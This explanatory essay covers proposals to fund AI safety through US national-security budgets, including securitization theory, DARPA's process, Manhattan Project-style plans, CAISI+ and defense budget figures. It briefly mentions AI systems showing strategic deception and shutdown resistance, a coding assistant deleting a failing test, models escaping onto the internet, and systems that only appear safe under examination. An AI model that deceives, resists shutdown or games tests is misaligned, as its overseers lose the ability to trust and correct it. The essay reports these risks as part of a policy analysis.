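# Funding AI Safety as National Security: The Proposals, the Money and the Hazards

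## What does it mean to treat AI risk as a national security problem?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Companies, philanthropists and a handful of government bodies pay for most of it. Some advocates want funding from the defense establishment, which has much more money, so they describe AI risk as a threat to the state that defense and intelligence institutions should handle. This is the national security framing. It has received the most attention in the United States, where proposals range from single military research programs to a Manhattan Project for AI.

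Treating AI risk as a national security problem could give safety research access to defense budgets, which are far larger than its own. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for fiscal year 2027. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, had $4.3 billion in 2026. The framing also makes funding easier to win, because a senator can defend money that protects Americans from an enemy more easily than money for finding out what goals training has given a neural network. In return, security institutions would gain influence over what the research is for, who may read it and which dangers it studies.

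### Safety and security

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is misaligned in a small way. The larger fear is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it or switch it off. Misuse can happen without any fault in the system, when a user asks a model for help making a pathogen or breaking into a bank and it complies.

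AI security, which is narrower than AI safety, is work to stop hostile actors from attacking, stealing or misusing AI systems. If a model that balances an electricity grid fails on an unusually cold morning and blacks out a city, that is a safety failure but not a security failure, because nobody attacked the model. It would be a security failure if a foreign intelligence service copied the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), even if the model kept working perfectly.

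The advocacy group behind the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compared an exclusive concern with misuse to ignoring whether an airplane is safe and worrying only about the pilot. It was reacting to the British government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to shutdown, the group pointed out, and neither problem needs a human perpetrator. (Chinese, it added, has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security.)

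Misuse is a problem in both AI safety and national security, which is a large part of why the bargain between them looks natural. A defense official needs little persuading that a terrorist with a capable biology model is the defense department's concern. Officials are harder to persuade about alignment, because the problem doesn't involve an enemy.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Scholars of international relations call what the advocates are attempting "securitization". *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the theory its fullest treatment. It describes securitization as the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies extraordinary measures.

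*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes how an issue comes to be treated as a security problem. A securitizing actor, often a political leader, claims that something threatens the existence of a referent object, the thing that must survive, which has traditionally been the nation-state. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the actor gains legitimacy for steps that ordinary politics would block, such as secrecy or action without the usual constraints.

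Wæver's early work treated naming something a security matter as enough to make it one. *Securitisation and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) recounts that by 1998 Wæver and his co-authors were calling such a statement only a "securitising move", which becomes securitization when the audience consents. For example, the head of an AI company might tell a Senate committee that an uncontrolled system could kill millions of Americans, and ask for a crash program exempt from normal procurement rules. The executive is the actor, the American population is the referent object and the senators are the audience. If the senators are not persuaded, the executive's statement remains a securitising move.

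Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say explicitly that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal persuaded people, not that the threat is real. Persuasion can fail when a danger is real and succeed when it is imaginary. Washington has begun to talk about AI as a security threat, but that is poor evidence of whether it is one. An advocate who chose the framing for its budget appeal may still be right about the threat. Wæver generally preferred to move issues off the security agenda and back into open political argument, and he warned that states may exploit securitization to expand their power.

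Two of the gaps in securitization theory matter for funding. McDonald objects that the theory's focus on the speech of powerful people leaves out bureaucratic practice, which can also turn something into a security matter. A new budget line or a transferred office might do that without any speech. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, similarly argues that the theory explains why AI has entered the security agenda but offers little on how governments then act on the threat.

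Officials can also talk about security in different terms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press, and distinguished a language of threats, which names an adversary and calls for urgent action, from a language of risks, which calls for precautions and continuing management. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes they assigned and "regulation" 3.34%. The report mentioned China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60% of the codes and regulation 20.32%. The two documents therefore framed AI as a security issue differently, but the counts don't show how either document affected spending. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the language of risk supports more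 durable and cooperative policy.

The distinction also affects how much securitization the bargain needs. A military research program of ordinary size is routine for a security institution and can start without suspending normal politics, but a government takeover of frontier AI development would not be routine. Advocates who speak of "national security" may mean either, and the two probably carry different hazards.

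Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing to be protected is larger than one state, such as humanity. Buzan and Wæver use the term for cases where many smaller security concerns are organized under one global danger.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, fits that pattern. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* as a national framing instead, in which rivals such as China threaten the United States, which stands for the "free world". The two framings can work together, since a state that requires its AI developers to stop their systems from helping with biological weapons also protects other states. They can also conflict. The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose dissertation abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*,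 found that consensus or rivalry among great powers was central to whether macrosecuritization succeeded.

### An early approach to security officials

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was an early attempt to present catastrophic AI risk to national security officials. Drexel and Withers thought that two more prominent debates, one about bias and present-day harms and the other about human extinction, had drawn attention away from dangers that these officials should see as their responsibility.

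Drexel and Withers sorted crises by what a state can do about them. Emergencies and disasters call for local and regional responses. A catastrophe demands the highest levels of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event would overwhelm every state's ability to respond. The scale suits government readers because it ranks a danger by who in government has to deal with it. Drexel and Withers then pointed officials to catastrophes, arguing that those risks were less speculative, nearer in time, and often variants of things the government already worried about, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial meltdown.

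Their framework does include alignment and loss of control, under "technical safety challenges", together with robustness, adversarial attacks and interpretability (the study of how a model produces its outputs). The other headings cover dangerous new capabilities, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the conditions in which companies and countries develop it, including underinvestment in technical safety research.

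What CNAS asked officials to take on was fairly modest:

- use "catastrophic" and "existential" precisely, a request it also addressed to companies and journalists;
- have the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, with other agencies, look harder at the risks of putting AI into fields such as biosecurity, finance and nuclear command and control;
- support better testing of what foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, are able to do;
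- plan for AI catastrophes that begin abroad, where CNAS thought China an unusually likely source because of its haste, its record of crisis mismanagement and its censorship of accidents;
- work with allies on international measures, for example norms for autonomous weapons.

None of the five asks for an alignment research budget. CNAS also warned officials not to focus so heavily on the worst cases that the United States fell behind in an essential technology. In the terms of securitization theory, the referent object was the health, security and economy of the United States, and the measures were hardly extraordinary. Alignment was one item on a long list, and the extinction scenarios that motivate many safety researchers were mostly left out, which may well have been necessary to get officials to listen.

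### From a budget request to a research contract

In the United States, the executive requests defense money, Congress authorizes programs, and Congress separately appropriates the funds, so persuading officials is only part of getting a program funded. People who announce "new funding" often blur these steps.

The request normally reaches Congress in early February. The armed services committees of the House and Senate then write the National Defense Authorization Act, which permits programs and sets policy. The act for fiscal year 2025 authorized $883.7 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act explains that an authorization does not let an agency spend money. Authorizations have been a fairly reliable sign of what Congress will fund later, but an advocate who gets a safety program into the act still needs Congress to fund it.

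The money comes from appropriations, which different committees write. If Congress misses the October 1 start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at a set rate, such as the previous year's. A rate based on the previous year's spending leaves little money for new programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations describes continuing resolutions as temporary, but according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the military operated under one for all of fiscal year 2025, for the first time in its history.

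The 2027 budget shows how uncertain early figures are. DARPA's enacted budget for 2026 was $4.322 billion, and the President requested $5.039 billion for 2027, an increase of $717 million, but Congress had still not settled the 2027 appropriations in late November 2026. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, expected the final defense total to be closer to $1 trillion, Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026). According to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, the administration had requested nearly $69 billion of the bill's total as one-time spending, and the committee moved that sum into the regular annual budget to make it more predictable. Predictable funding matters for research that takes several years.

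The defense budget also uses "research" more broadly than a scientist would. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, sorts its research, development, test and evaluation budget by numbered codes. Basic research is 6.1, applied research 6.2 and advanced technology development 6.3. For alignment, a study of why trained networks acquire unintended goals might count as 6.1, a general method for detecting such goals as 6.2, and a monitor running in a prototype military system as 6.3. The higher codes cover work such as prototypes, full system development and upgrades to equipment in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on research funding puts the total for 6.1 to 6.3 at $22.4 billion in fiscal year 2023, or 16% of the main research account. Basic research alone received $2.8 billion in fiscal year 2021, of which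 $1.6 billion went to universities.

Nearly all of DARPA's money falls under 6.1 to 6.3, and the agency spends it in an unusual way. Its program managers create their own programs and need not use peer review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), though they need approval from their office director and the agency's director. At the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science, program managers generally inherit their programs and follow the rankings of peer-review panels. Most DARPA managers stay only three to five years, which gives them a strong reason to work quickly.

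Fisher (2021), in *Serving as a DARPA PM*, describes from the inside how managers create and run programs. A new manager arrives with an idea and tests it against the Heilmeier Catechism, eight questions named after a DARPA director of the 1970s. Every DARPA program begins with these questions, according to the agency's *Structured for innovation*. They cover what the program would do, stated without jargon; how people do it now; what is new in the approach; who cares; what the risks are; how much it will cost; how long it will take; and what the mid-term and final "exams" are. Fisher adds a ninth question, why DARPA should get involved. The manager then has thirty minutes to pitch the program to the agency's leaders and another thirty to answer their questions. If they approve, the manager publishes a call for proposals, picks the research teams with help from a panel of government experts,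 and supervises them closely, dropping approaches that stop looking promising.

Here the national security framing only has to persuade a few people in one room, who need answers to "who cares?" and "why DARPA?" That is far easier than persuading a nation that it faces an existential threat. Fisher's own program, HACMS, passed this test even though its subject, formal methods, was unfashionable and had a reputation for working only on toy problems. Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified. DARPA spent $80 million on them over four and a half years because software that resists hacking has plain military value.

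HACMS also had a final test that anyone could understand. In 2017 a professional team of attackers, with extensive knowledge of the system and full control of one section of a Boeing helicopter's mission computer, tried to break out of that section and disrupt the aircraft while it was flying with two test pilots aboard, but failed. This tested security against an adversary, and it is much less obvious what the equivalent test for an alignment program would be.

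## What programs have been proposed?

Most advocates of defense-scale money for AI safety want something much larger than a single DARPA program like HACMS, but they disagree about what the money should buy. Some would fund safety research or a center that tests AI systems for the government. Others expect the state to take charge of building advanced AI, with safety work as part of that project. The most expensive program would cost thousands of times as much as the cheapest. Several are nevertheless named after the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

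### Safety research at scale

Samuel Hammond made an early and detailed case in May 2023, first in Politico and then in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He thought AI was moving too fast for the ordinary channels of government. His project would have five functions:

- bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and head off a race among themselves;
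- build government-owned data centers with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet;
- compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models inside secure facilities;
- let academics and other outsiders study the insides of large models;
- provide a cloud platform on which the government could train models for its own use, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

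Only the alignment collaboration and the outside access are safety research in the ordinary sense. Coordinating the companies is closer to regulation, and the cloud platform is government procurement.

Hammond sorted AI development into tiers, as biology labs do with dangerous organisms. Companies could keep extending existing models freely, which covered virtually all commercial work at the time. A company that wanted to build something a little more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would have to disclose its plans confidentially, accept tests and audits, and keep the weights closed. The largest training runs could take place only in government data centers, some of them top secret. The Department of Energy or a civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would oversee the system, with no role for the Pentagon.

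Hammond's economic argument is that companies train models they expect to sell, and a model that gives up some performance to be easier to interpret is hard to sell. No company was rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. Researchers could also learn a good deal from a model trained to behave badly, but Hammond thought that was too risky for a private firm. The government can pay for both because it doesn't need a return. He thought interpretability research was especially short of resources, since few researchers had unrestricted access to large models and even fewer had the computing power to test them. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did.

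Hammond also wanted the government to train models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some it had reason to think were dangerous. Officials would then learn what such models can do years before companies could afford to train them. He accepted that this might produce a runaway superintelligence, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. Much of his safety project would therefore involve advancing capabilities before studying them.

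Hammond did not draw up a budget, but he suggested that several billion dollars would be enough to train models at the limits of what was possible. He compared an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4 with the original Manhattan Project's cost of about $24 billion in 2023 dollars, a sum he called pocket change for the US government. That comparison is now out of date. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) puts the Manhattan Project at around $30 billion and promised investment in Stargate, a privately funded venture for data centers and other AI infrastructure, at between $100 billion and $500 billion. A government that spends several billion dollars can no longer expect to see further ahead than the companies do. Hammond's stronger argument is for training models that nobody would buy, which doesn't depend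 on outspending industry.

An advocate of a "Manhattan-sized" program could mean $24 billion in total or about $100 billion a year. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, estimate that the bomb project took about 0.4% of American GDP annually, which would now be about $100 billion a year.

Three days after Hammond's post, a sociologist and statistician writing in Salon (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would keep more strictly to safety. Governments would fund an international effort, which could take the form of a single air-gapped facility, grants to university labs, or cash prizes, perhaps including $1 billion for a complete solution to alignment. The author warned that the project would become another force pushing capabilities forward unless it stayed focused on safety. An international effort is harder to fund from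 one country's defense budget.

Around the time of Donald Trump's return to office, Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of the technology company AE Studio, wrote *How Trump can make AI safe* for the Las Vegas Review-Journal, making the case to conservatives for "massively increased funding" for neglected approaches to alignment. He argued that unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese-built AI. Nobody knows which approach will work, and the established ones may not, so he would fund many unconventional ones at once. That is a sensible way to spend money under uncertainty, but it hardly needs a Manhattan Project, since DARPA's program managers can already back unfashionable ideas. Rosenblatt also wanted the project to prioritize capabilities as well as alignment, partly because he believes the best alignment research improves both.

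### A testing center with a line to the President

The smallest program has the most detailed budget. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists that uses mid-2025 figures, proposes enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body (formerly the US AI Safety Institute). The enlarged center, "CAISI+", would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. CAISI had about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's budget.

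CAISI+ would stay in the Commerce Department and recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. They would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities and for behavior such as deception or power-seeking, and would carry out and fund research on alignment, control and security. The center's director would become the principal adviser to the President and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director would also have authority to put threat assessments into the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence digest, and to convene emergency meetings of senior officials.

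The plan calls for secrecy because some tests require a model's weights and others use sensitive data, for example about the design of nuclear weapons. The center would have to hold a copy of the weights, which a foreign intelligence service could try to steal. The memo therefore asks for an air-gapped core facility that can withstand attacks by states, while less sensitive tests would run on computers at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The cluster could be small, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas one version of Meta's Llama model took 16,000 to train. Without a secure facility, the center could not hold weights at acceptable risk, and its evaluations would be much more limited.

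Congress would authorize CAISI+ for five years and receive annual reports, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would review it after three years. The memo cites national security to argue for urgency and for access to the President, but the money would come from new appropriations for a civilian department, not from the defense budget.

### A government project to build advanced AI

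Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the government to take control of advanced AI whether or not anyone campaigns for it. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. He calls this claim descriptive, but he also argues that the project is the only sane option.

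Aschenbrenner imagines that a few more leaps in capability, together with a frightening demonstration such as an AI helping a novice make a biological weapon, will convince officials to act. The leading companies would then merge, "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. The venture would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling classified material, under extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the original Manhattan Project, and to avoid repeating that, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials.

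Aschenbrenner gives no budget or research plan for safety. His argument for safety is about who makes the decisions. Competing companies may race through the most dangerous period because each fears the others won't wait. A single project with a clear lead over China could use part of that lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months when its alignment measurements look ambiguous. A company's caution also does little good if China has already stolen its model weights, and Aschenbrenner thinks only the government can prevent the theft. But he admits he isn't confident the government would handle these choices well. In his own example, officials are considering the delay when intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead, and nothing in his proposal determines whether they would still delay.

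Aschenbrenner also wants a "sane chain of command", like the one for nuclear weapons, in place of chief executives who answer to nobody. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, shares his worry about individual executives deciding when to release powerful models, but her account of nuclear command makes it a less reassuring example. The American President has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Members of Congress have introduced legislation to restrict the use of that authority for a first strike, and polling indicates that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person holding it. To restrain the government, Aschenbrenner relies on courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. Those checks are real, but a fast, secret project would probably strain them.

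He complains that hardly anyone has worked out how to organize such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) took up that problem in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, after interviewing experts in AI safety and governance. She asks how to reduce the dangers if the government centralizes AI development, and takes no position on whether it should. She notes that the President might be able to do it without nationalizing any company, by using the Defense Production Act to compel firms to accept contracts and to control the supply of computing hardware, although whether this is feasible is contested.

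Her paper announces four priorities but sets out three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, since researchers have reached little consensus on that. It should keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly if the evidence suggests that nobody can do so safely. And from the start its leaders should plan for what happens after AGI arrives, including how they would use an advantage over rivals without violence and without provoking retaliation. Seven safety features follow:

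- regular reports on risk from technical staff to the leadership, with emergency channels, a formal way to dissent and protection for whistleblowers;
- pause protocols, under which either staff or leaders can halt work, and which require a positive case for safety before each new stage;
- a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block key decisions, such as training a new model;
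- internal auditors, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks;
- a geopolitics division that tracks foreign progress and prepares responses to crises such as the theft of model weights, military threats or an internal power grab;
- a project to develop technology for verifying international limits on AI;
- a plan for automated research that limits what AI systems may do on their own and directs them toward safety as well as capabilities.

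The reporting rules are the most concrete. Staff would report at regular intervals (quarterly, for example), whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Reporting thresholds would be lower than those for a pause, to give leaders time to react. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

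The board's veto probably matters most, because reports and audits change little unless someone can act on them over the objections of leaders who want to win. A government in a hurry would also be more tempted to leave out the veto than any other feature, so Congress would have to give the board its power by law before the race felt so urgent that a veto looked like an obstacle.

### The same name for a race

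In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, also called for a Manhattan Project in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the secretary of defense to give items that AI depends on a "DX rating", which moves orders to the front of suppliers' queues.

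The recommendation does not mention safety research. When Axios (2025) asked about the risk of losing control of AGI, commissioner Michael Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. He added that there were risks along the way and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues", but he did not say whether any owner could control such a system. Kuiken expected the project to involve contracts with industry and said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted the lack of a specific funding plan.

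Others in Washington have since used the Manhattan Project name. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons recounts. Later that year President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. His order describes it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The commentary site CAFE found it telling that he compared it to a bomb program rather than a scientific one such as the Human Genome Project.

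Few of the proposals include a budget, and the largest funding requests tend to be the least detailed.

| Proposal | Date | Sum | Host | Secrecy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, Foundation for American Innovation | May 2023 | Several billion dollars for training; $24 billion as a comparison | Energy Department or a civilian agency such as NIST | Air-gapped data centers, some top secret; confidential disclosure by companies |
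| San Francisco Project, Salon | May 2023 | No total; perhaps a $1 billion prize | None specified; governments would pay | None specified; an air gap if it has a single site |
| Rosenblatt of AE Studio, Las Vegas Review-Journal | Around the start of 2025 | None given | None specified | None specified |
| CAISI+, Federation of American Scientists | Uses mid-2025 figures | $155–275 million for setup, then $67–155 million a year | Commerce Department | Air-gapped core facility; national laboratories for less sensitive tests |
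| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | 2024 | Trillions of dollars, mostly for chips and power | Joint venture of companies and government | SCIF, extreme vetting, constant monitoring |
| Centralized AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse | September 2025 | None given | Federal government, no particular agency | Protected channels for dissent and whistleblowing inside the project |
| AGI program, U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | November 2024 | None given | Left to the executive branch | None specified |

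### Is alignment anything like the bomb?

The Manhattan Project set out to build a single product, the atomic bomb, for a single customer, the American government at war. The physicists knew they had succeeded when a device exploded in New Mexico in July 1945. If alignment has no comparable end product, a "Manhattan Project" for it may not achieve what the name implies, even with a large budget, and if it has no single customer, nobody is in a position to receive the result.

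Aschenbrenner recalls that in 1940 many scientists doubted an atomic bomb was possible, but they could at least say what one would do. Judges of the billion-dollar prize in the Salon essay would have more trouble recognizing an aligned system because, as the essay warns, a system that behaves well under examination may only be acting as if it were safe. The problem is harder still because companies release AI models to millions of people instead of keeping them, as governments kept their bombs. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing comparable in nuclear weapons. Alignment has to hold up for all those users and in each later model.

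Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make a broader objection. They distinguish "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. A tame problem, such as a chess puzzle, has a clear statement and a recognizable solution. A wicked problem has no agreed statement and no point at which the work is finished, and attempts to solve it tend to change it. They place AI risk in the wicked class and say that it is "not primarily a technical challenge". On that view even a brilliant laboratory could deliver only part of what is needed, because the behavior of companies and states makes up much of the danger. (The three also reject a Manhattan Project for AGI because rivals would move to stop it, as Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported.)

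The objection is strongest against a promise to "solve alignment". Smaller pieces of the work have end products whose success a program manager could check, such as a method that reliably detects hidden goals or a test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

The atomic bomb had a single customer, the government, and that condition is even harder to reproduce for AI. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are all in the private sector. A South China Morning Post commentary on the Genesis Mission likewise describes the American state as a "mere tenant" where it was once a sovereign owner. The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed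 the stock market. Stopping the AI boom might well do so, which makes it much harder for a government to order a halt on safety grounds.

For safety research, this means that the buyer and the user are different. The government could pay for an excellent alignment method that companies then ignore because it slows their models down. The larger proposals deal with this by creating a single customer. Hammond would compel the companies to cooperate, and Aschenbrenner expects them to merge under government direction. Much of the coercion in those plans is meant to get the results used, whereas a plan that only paid for research would depend on companies adopting them voluntarily. CAISI+ doesn't use the Manhattan name, but it comes closest to the bomb project in this respect, because it would produce assessments of particular models, and the President and the National Security Council are obvious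 customers for the most serious warnings.

Critics have offered other models. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat now at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer the Apollo program, which was public and civilian and produced technology for many uses. They think a secret military project would make the public suspicious of AI, and one of their plan's seven aims is to invest heavily in safety and security research. Coral, in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, considers the nuclear analogy counterproductive. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* takes as its model the program that sped Covid vaccines to market. These models would change the secrecy and the role of the state, but they don't give an AI program a defined end product like the Moon landing, the genome sequence or the vaccine.

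Defenders of the nuclear analogy reply that it can be useful without being close. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She grants many of the differences that critics raise: AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, private firms develop much of it, experts disagree about its risks, and it is changing quickly and unpredictably. But she argues that most of what scholars get from the analogy doesn't depend on the two technologies being similar. Nuclear history gives them concepts for describing strategic rivalry and examples of policies that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

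Hammond defends the analogy similarly. He concedes that it is imperfect and uses it mainly to contrast his view with calls for a pause, since the physicists tried to master atomic weapons rather than slow them down. That is a fair use of history, and Hatz is probably right that the comparison helps large ideas get attention. But it doesn't help anyone decide how much an alignment program should cost or how to tell whether it has worked. Anyone can also use the name to get that attention. Hammond used it in 2023 for a safety project, and eighteen months later the commission used it for a race to AGI that left safety out. Rosenblatt later agreed with the commission that America needed a Manhattan Project for AI, but asked for alignment to be included.

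## How much money could defense budgets supply, and how much has reached safety research?

The Trump administration asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal year 2027, the largest request the Pentagon has ever made. The Congressional Research Service puts the Pentagon's share at $1.45 trillion, 44% more than the $1.01 trillion Congress enacted for 2026. Most of that money would pay for troops, weapons, munitions and buildings, and Congress is not going to give those up to fund alignment research. The budget lines for AI and autonomy are a better guide to how much the defense budget might provide for safety.

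The largest of those lines is for drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) tests unmanned systems and the software that coordinates them, and it took over a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones. It received $225.9 million in 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. That would apparently be the biggest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Some of the increase is probably existing spending under a new heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request brings together all the department's unmanned efforts, including procurement, training and maintenance.

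People sometimes cite a smaller figure from the year before, $13.4 billion, as the Pentagon's 2026 request for "AI and autonomy". The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) lists that money under "autonomous and remotely operated systems" in the air, on land and at sea, so it could include a remotely piloted boat with no AI. The document separately lists $20.3 billion for science and technology, 8% more than in 2025. Alignment research would fit more naturally there, beside other basic and applied research.

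In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for "Pace Setting Projects", which would apply AI to cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. The department also wants to replace its scattered clusters of AI chips with government-owned infrastructure. This spending is meant to get AI into the military faster, though safety researchers might find a use for some of the computing power.

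### What Congress has offered

Nearly all of the drone money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress pass some budget measures by a simple majority. The regular budget request included $1 billion of DAWG's $54.6 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion was in a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass separately. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department put one-time increases and fast-changing technology in that package partly because it would have more freedom over when to commit the money.

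Congress has shown little interest in the package. By August 2026, three of the four committees that handle the defense budget had written their bills. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) reports that all three accepted the regular request of $1.1 trillion and none included the $350 billion. Several Republican lawmakers said they did not see enough votes for it. The party was working on a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions and cover other costs of the war with Iran.

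The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for DAWG in its bill, the same as the regular request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed "additional" funding of $3 billion, which the committee's Republicans say they spread across the military services. *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), the Senate bill, was still a committee draft in mid-November. DAWG may end up with a few billion dollars, a large increase from $225.9 million but less than a tenth of what the Pentagon wanted.

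The regular request alone is, by McDougal's count, about $91 billion more than everything Congress enacted for 2026, which included around $152 billion from an earlier reconciliation act. Congress is willing to spend far more on defense, but it has been selective about the form the money takes.

### The budgets of the safety programs

The budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, is tiny by comparison. House members (2026) told the leaders of the appropriations committee that Congress had given it $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for all AI research and measurement work at its parent agency, NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $11 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although much of the cut comes from dropping projects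 that Congress had added for particular places and institutions.

The British comparison is the Alignment Project, a grant program that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. It now has £27 million and has chosen its first 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funds, and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. None of the named partners is a defense ministry.

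| Program and year | Sum | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War, 2026 | $1.01 trillion | Enacted |
| Department of War, 2027 | $1.45 trillion | Requested; committee bills offer about $1.1 trillion |
| DAWG, 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| DAWG, 2027 | $54.6 billion | Requested; $1 billion in the House committee's bill, an additional $3 billion in the Senate committee's |
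| DARPA, 2026 | $4.3 billion | Enacted |
| CAISI, 2026 | $10 million | Appropriated |
| CAISI, 2027 | $28 million | Requested |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | Available; first 60 projects chosen |

One percent of the $54.6 billion drone request is $546 million. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at $1.35 to the pound, so that 1% would fund fifteen projects of that size, or CAISI at its current size for about fifty years.

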